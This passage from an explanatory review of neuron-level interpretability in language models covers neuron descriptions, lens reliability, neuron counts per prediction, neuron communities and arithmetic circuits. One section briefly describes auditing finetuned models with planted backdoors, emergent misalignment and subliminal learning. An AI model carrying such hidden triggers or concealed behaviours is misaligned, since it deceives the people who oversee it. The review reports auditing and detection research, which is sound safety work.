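The last objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm this, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so Shone and Dunlap conclude that a person can still read the fact from them.

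Suppose the model answers correctly whenever the right answer's score is at least 10, and 40 neurons each add 0.5, for a total of 20. Ablating any one neuron lowers the score to 19.5, so the answer stays right. It becomes wrong only when 21 of them are ablated. Each of the 40 descriptions may be correct, but no single neuron explains why the model gets the fact right. Being related to a fact is also a loose requirement. Neurons for "Texas", "capital" and "city" are as related to Houston having been a capital of the Republic of Texas as they are to Austin.

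### How reliable is the lens?

J averages over all kinds of text, so it can be wrong about a particular passage. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. Their improved version, the J++ lens, sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, then computes a separate Jacobian and learns a weight for each cluster. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The J++ lens was more reliable at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which suggests that some of the original lens's readings of neurons are wrong too.

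The lens also describes everything in terms of words the model might output, so it may miss an important effect of a neuron whose function is to change what a later layer attends to.

A reader commenting on *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* tested whether the lens is better than the text alone for detecting when a model is silently following a hint. On new data, the lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690, a smaller difference than the margin the commenter had set in advance. On control inputs with nothing to detect, the lens scored 0.591. The commenter counts this as chance, although the interval around it (0.532 to 0.659) lies above 0.5. This was one small test on whole activations, so it doesn't settle how well the lens works on single neurons.

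### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap ask whether neurons are useful for safety work. They treat a neuron as a steering vector with a built-in condition, because it adds its vector only when the context opens its gate. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search finds a suitable neuron by searching the neurons' most activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. This requires no training or labelled examples.

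Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So, as in the comparisons with SAEs, a trained classifier is the better choice when labels are already available.

For steering, adding a neuron's vector to the stream worked about as well as trained methods. This is unlikely to be luck from having many candidates. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, but its stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the best of 458,752 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.08 with the direction one wanted. A neuron's vector also has an advantage over a learned direction as evidence about mechanism, because the model itself adds this vector during normal use. However, steering applies the vector even in contexts where the neuron's gate would be closed, so the effect may differ from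 what the neuron normally does.

Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models with known hidden behaviours, such as backdoors (harmful behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger), emergent misalignment, and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. Neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. The comparison is easy because finetuning leaves the set of neurons unchanged. Two SAEs trained separately on the two models would have different features, which the researcher would first have to match.

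### The number of neurons per prediction

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, 17 ordinary (dense) and six mixtures of experts. The study allowed each model's loss to rise by at most 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model had to keep at each token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
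| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number in use at each token still rose about twentyfold. The falling share supports the claim that neurons are selective, but so many are still in use that a person would struggle to follow a prediction.

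These counts are far larger than the 200 neurons of the verb-agreement circuits, partly because the tasks differ. A verb-agreement circuit only has to preserve the model's preference for one verb form over another, and the other neurons keep their average activations. The loss covers every possible next word in ordinary text, and the other neurons are set to zero. A narrow behaviour can therefore have a small circuit even if hundreds of thousands of neurons contribute to each prediction.

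The study also qualifies the original figure of 7.8%. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for each token, but also kept all of the shared expert's neurons. Counting those, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons, as expected if the shared expert has 512 neurons ((320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%). Ranking all of these neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%, which is still sparse.

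Experts may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If a router sends only legal text to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem specialised in law whatever they compute. In two other mixtures of experts, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the selectivity there came from the sorting. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B may be different, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing.

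### What weak activations do

Most of the favourable results concern strong activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) found that in image classifiers the highest activations account for only a very small part of a neuron's causal effect. Inputs that activate a neuron weakly were also often too unlike those that activate it strongly to be guessed from them. The paper proposes describing a neuron as a weighted sum of several concepts.

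Weak activations can account for most of a neuron's effect. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one input out of 1,000, an activation of 1 on 200 others, and 0 on the rest. If its effect is proportional to its activation, the strong activation contributes 10 and the weak ones contribute 200, or 95% of the total. A description based only on the strongest input would be accurate but miss nearly all of the neuron's effect.

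Tigges and colleagues found the opposite in Qwen3.6, where strong activations carry most of the influence. Both findings may be right, because neurons in image classifiers and gated neurons in language models have different activation functions, and the two studies use different thresholds for what counts as strong. The measurements on dense language models fall somewhere in between, since those models, even the largest Gemma 3, needed more than a fifth of their neurons at each token. A description that covers only a neuron's top few per cent of activations may therefore be less complete for a dense model than for Qwen3.6.

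### Controls and unfamiliar text

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it did not correct for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability has the same problem, because probes, SAEs and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives.

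For neuron descriptions, this would mean describing the neurons of an untrained copy of the model in the same way. Those descriptions could easily pass the detection test, as happened in similar tests of SAE features. They would be much less likely to pass the simulation test, because an untrained model predicts text no better than guessing, so ablating one of its neurons does no consistent damage for a description to repair. The 73% is therefore better evidence than the 95%.

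A description can also depend on the text in which researchers looked for examples. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that the same neuron could seem to stand for different concepts in different collections of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) raises this concern about the Goodfire results. The writer argues that safety researchers need explanations mainly for behaviour nobody expected, and suggests testing explanations on new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The writer also proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should predict more about the model's behaviour than someone could tell from reading the prompt.

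Writing new text that activates a neuron partly addresses the problem, since that text was not in the collection. But the description determines what the new text is about, so the test covers only text to which the description already applies. This is a serious gap because summaries of the transformers that matched brackets fit familiar patterns almost perfectly but failed on unfamiliar ones.

### Would knowing every neuron explain the model?

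*Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the replies that MIT Technology Review collected in October, before the technical studies came out. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who co-authored the stricter 2023 tests, said that Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch and does not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression, and put the share of the best models' workings that researchers understand at below 0.01%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture.

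Tigges and colleagues have now published measurements, which somewhat weakens the charge that the essay is a hunch. Hilton's objection does not depend on those measurements. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% refer to different things. Cammarata estimates how many neurons have a main job that a person can name. Hilton's figure refers to how much of what the model does anyone can explain, and a list of neurons' jobs leaves much of that out.

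Engineers know exactly what each of the microprocessor's 3,510 transistors does, and the same short description fits nearly all of them. To explain how the chip adds, they also need to know how the transistors form gates and the gates form adders. Descriptions of single neurons likewise leave out how the neurons connect. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and each pair is a possible connection. A researcher can compute the direct connection between any two of these neurons from the weights, but a person cannot read 100 billion numbers. A complete set of neuron descriptions would also leave attention unexplained.

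The descriptions are also difficult to combine in practice. The simulation test replaces one neuron's activations with predictions while the rest of the model runs normally. To explain the whole model, the descriptions would have to work when all the neurons are predicted at once, and errors in early layers would then change the inputs to later ones. A score of 73% for single neurons does not show whether those errors would cancel or accumulate.

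Chip designers built the chip from standard parts, so one explanation of an adder covers every adder. Neuron researchers may not have this solution to the problem of scale. If trained networks also reuse a few kinds of circuit, readable neurons would make these much easier to find, and the effort would not grow in proportion to the number of connections, as it would if most circuits were one of a kind. Cammarata's optimism relies partly on AI agents doing this work at a scale that people could not manage.

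Two leading teams had meanwhile moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes their turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that matter directly for safety. This helps explain Nanda's reply, since cleaner neurons matter less to a team that no longer aims to understand every part. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in December. The team there had mainly tried to break models into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now prioritises describing models at several levels of abstraction, as well as work that could help within about 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

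These decisions reflect urgency as much as evidence. Lindsey's reasons include recent incidents of misbehaviour and the growing amount of reasoning that models do without writing down. None of this shows that a full account in terms of neurons is impossible, and a readable neuron may be very useful to an investigator who has to explain one incident.

According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. They do matter for the facts that Shone and Dunlap traced, because the model's answer depends on the sum of many neurons' contributions, even though a person can recognise what each neuron contributes.

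## Neuron communities: higher-level components built from existing neurons

If a model's answer depends on the sum of many neurons' contributions, researchers need to know which neurons work together. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Shilov, Fel and colleagues looked for such groups, which they call communities, in Llama 3.1 8B. A community contains only neurons the model already has, so finding one doesn't require training a dictionary of features. Shilov and colleagues started with ten million varied prompts, found thousands of candidate groups, and only then examined what each group does, whereas circuit studies usually start with a task the researcher has chosen.

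### Earlier ways of grouping neurons

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used only the weights to look for groups of neurons with strong connections inside the group and weak connections to the rest. Large image classifiers divided into such groups more cleanly than 99 out of 100 versions with shuffled connections, but this doesn't show what the groups do.

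In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed similar groups of neurons one at a time and compared the damage with the damage from removing random groups of the same size from the same layer. Unusually important groups were more common than chance would predict, but in several networks the average group was no more important than a random one.

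Later studies grouped the neurons of language models. *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) divided the neurons in each layer into 16 groups. Disturbing the 3% of groups most specialised in a function brought performance close to guessing, and did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons. *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used independent component analysis to group neurons by their activity. Silencing certain groups, which typically contained less than 2% of the neurons, substantially impaired the model.

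### From ten million prompts to candidate groups

Shilov and colleagues group neurons by their effect on the output. For each prompt, they take the model's most likely next token and estimate how much each neuron contributed to it at the last position:

attribution = |activation × gradient of the token's log probability|.

They keep the five neurons with the highest attributions in each of the first 30 layers and leave out the last two layers, where attributions are spread over more neurons.

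They then build a graph that links neurons that often appear in the top five on the same prompts. Neurons that appear very often will coincide by chance, so the weight of a link is a z-score:

z = (times together − times expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance.

An average neuron is in its layer's top five on about 3,500 of the ten million prompts, so two average neurons should coincide about once by chance. If they coincide 12 times, z is about 10. Two neurons that each appear on a million prompts should coincide about 100,000 times by chance, so 101,000 coincidences give a z of only about 3. Shilov and colleagues keep a link if z is at least 8 and the neurons coincide at least five times.

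Next, an algorithm called Leiden divides the graph into communities. It looks for the division with the highest value of

total weight of links within communities − γ × number of pairs within communities.

The resolution γ determines how closely linked a community must be. Suppose two groups of three neurons have nine links between them, each with a weight of 50. Merging the groups adds 9 × 50 to the first term and 9 × γ to the second, so the algorithm merges them only if γ is below 50. Different mechanisms may need different resolutions, so Shilov and colleagues use six values from 32 to 1,024 and pool the results. They discard communities with more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which are in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

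### Three tests of a community

The graph shows only which neurons tend to matter together, so Shilov and colleagues test each candidate by ablation on new prompts. They measure the change in the model's predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is a token's original probability and q its probability after the ablation, then

KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q).

For example, if the model was certain of a token, a divergence of 0.2 means the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means it has fallen to 50%.

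The tests cover some or all of the layers in which the community has neurons. In these layers, the researchers set neurons to zero at the last position of the prompt. A community passes if it meets three conditions:

| Test | Neurons removed in the chosen layers | Divergence required |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |
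| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |

The third test is needed because some layers hardly affect a given prediction. Any group of neurons in those layers would look sufficient, since removing all the others would hardly change the prediction.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community promotes words that start with a vowel after the article "an". Shilov and colleagues examined six of its neurons, each in a different layer between 2 and 14, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They sampled these prompts without checking whether the community passed its tests on them.

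Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", for instance, the most likely next word changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons changed most predictions very little. When the researchers kept only the six neurons and four always-on ones, out of the 86,016 in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. With only the four always-on neurons it was 3.15, so those four cannot account for the low divergence on their own.

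Removing the six neurons therefore did more damage than removing almost everything in their layers. This may be because other neurons in those layers favour words that would fit after "a", and the six normally outweigh them.

The full community is also specific to this task. Of the 20,339 prompts on which it passed all three tests, 99.7% ended in the article "an". But the six neurons don't explain why the model chooses "essential" over other words that start with a vowel. That choice also depends on attention and on the other layers, which ran normally.

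### Why ablating one neuron can miss its role

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed. They kept the always-on neurons and removed the other neurons in those layers.

| Community neurons kept | Mean divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
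| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

The layer-14 neuron can produce most of the group's effect by itself, yet removing it from the full group makes almost no difference. A researcher who removed each neuron alone would measure effects of about 0.01 at most, but removing all six together raises the divergence by 4.5. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

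Simple addition can produce this pattern, as in the earlier example of 40 neurons whose combined score was well above the level needed for the right answer.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) compares redundant neurons to two people who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time finds no cause. Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown such a case in a large language model, where the effects of several units usually add up and each remains measurable. The "an" community comes close to such a case.

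Ablation can also mislead because later parts of the network respond to the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers removed one attention layer, another had a larger effect and partly made up for the loss. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later units are not switching on to repair damage. They studied four language models that judged whether statements were true, and found that a later unit's contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line:

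contribution = own + γ × λ.

Here λ is the strength of the signal from an earlier neuron. It is 1 normally, 0 if the signal is missing and −1 if it is reversed. This γ is unrelated to the resolution above. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The later unit then contributes −2 normally and +1 without the signal. If the earlier neuron contributes 10 directly, removing its signal lowers the total from 8 to 1, a drop of 7 instead of 10.

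Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 52 opposed it in this way and 16 reinforced it. Ahmad and colleagues selected units whose outputs concern truth or falsity, so the proportions may differ for other units. For units that reinforce the signal, ablation would overstate the earlier neuron's direct contribution.

Mueller recommends activating units as well as ablating them, and searching over sets of units. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) supports the first suggestion. Circuits found only by disrupting a working model missed some of the units that can substitute for each other, and circuits found by also restoring units to a disrupted model were more complete. The sufficiency test used for communities has a similar advantage, because it measures what a group can do when most of the other neurons in its layers are removed.

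However, the search for communities begins with gradients, which are small when slightly changing a neuron would make little difference. Taking the top five neurons per layer helps because the selection depends on how the gradients rank rather than on their absolute size, but neurons in a highly redundant group could still rank below the top five.

Not every community is redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

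### One prompt in ten

At least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of held-out prompts. The share was 8.7% for at least four layers and 3.3% for at least twelve. Even communities of at most 16 neurons covered about 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", meaning only that a community accounts for what the MLPs in certain layers contribute at the last position. Attention and the other layers run normally, as does everything at earlier positions. The tests also treat the chosen layers as a set. If a community passes in twelve layers, the prediction survives the removal of nearly all the other neurons in those layers, but the community may not matter in every layer.

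Some of the coverage is due to chance, since a prompt counts as covered if any of thousands of communities passes in any tested set of layers. To measure how much, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between communities, keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller run with one million prompts, the shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts and the real ones 9.9%. Most of the coverage therefore depends on which neurons are grouped together.

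The same run shows why grouping neurons by their effect matters. When the researchers chose the top neurons by activity alone, coverage was only 2.5 to 2.7%, slightly below that of the shuffled groups.

A language model sorted 5,281 of the communities by what they seem to do. Of these, 42% were for common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% mainly adjusted the probability of a particular word, often by suppressing it. Grammar accounted for only 3% of communities but 15% of the prompts that the sorted communities covered, because rules such as when to use "an" apply so often. Retrieval and computation together accounted for 4% of communities and 3% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues warn that the labels may be inaccurate or too broad. If the labels are roughly right, most of the components the method found choose words or format text, and far fewer recall facts or work out answers.

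For the remaining 90% of prompts, the model may not rely on a small group of neurons. The earlier measurements on other models make this plausible for many of these prompts, since preserving predictions took tens of thousands of neurons per token. But the method could also have missed some groups. The data may contain too few prompts of the right kind, and the algorithm assigns each neuron to only one community at a given resolution, although a neuron may take part in several mechanisms. The method also covers only the last position, so it can't connect a neuron that reads a number early in the prompt with one that uses the number later. And if other layers can compensate for the loss of the chosen layers, the prediction will fail the necessity tests even if a community describes the chosen layers well.

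### Twenty-eight neurons that add

The neurons in the "an" community can partly replace each other. In a group that performs addition, neurons supply different parts of the answer. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that it first adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February in later layers. When they copied the part of the residual stream that carries the result from such a question into an ordinary sum, the model gave the predicted number, 14 in this case, in over 60% of examples. (These include answers that were too high by exactly 100.)

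To find the neurons responsible, the researchers used interchange interventions to learn which directions in the residual stream carry the result. They then selected the neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors had more than 0.4 of their length along these directions, which gave 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set either these 28 neurons or the rest of the layer to zero. The questions about days, months and hours go up to one full cycle ahead.

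| Task | Normal | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

The 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to all four tasks. Accuracy stays well above chance without them, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

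The neurons represent a sum n as an angle on each of several circles, with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. On a circle with period T, the angle is 360° × n / T. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to one of the circles, and the vectors together point to the answer. For 18 + 4 = 22, the angle on the circle with period 10 is 72°, which stands for a last digit of 2.

Suppose just two neurons wrote to this circle, one horizontally and one vertically. To point to 72°, which represents a sum ending in 2, their activations would have to be about 0.31 and 0.95. But the first neuron would also be at 0.31 for a sum ending in 8, and the second would also be at 0.95 for a sum ending in 3, so both activations are needed to identify the digit. Someone who described each neuron separately would find that it responds to a repeating pattern of sums, and could easily miss that the group performs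 addition.

Using several circles makes the answer more precise. On the circle with period 100, the sums 22 and 23 are 3.6 degrees apart, while on the circle with period 2 they are on opposite sides. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons with period 2, some of the probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

The neurons that Arora and colleagues found for last digits, the tens digit, and odd or even sums seem to be exceptions. But their examples are in layers 21 and 28 of the version of Llama trained to follow instructions, so these neurons may be responding to a result that layer 18 has already computed.

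Feucht and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.4 by eye. They think they missed some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 mainly caused errors on sums of large numbers. These 28 neurons also provide a check on the first step of the search for communities. For each task, Shilov and colleagues ranked the layer's neurons by average attribution. The top 40 included 17 of the 28 neurons for addition, and 14 of the 15 that Feucht and colleagues had linked to days of the week. The full search found an addition community of only eight neurons, spread over layers 18 and 19. This community passed all three tests on a range of sums, so a community can be sufficient on the prompts where it passes and still contain only part of the mechanism.
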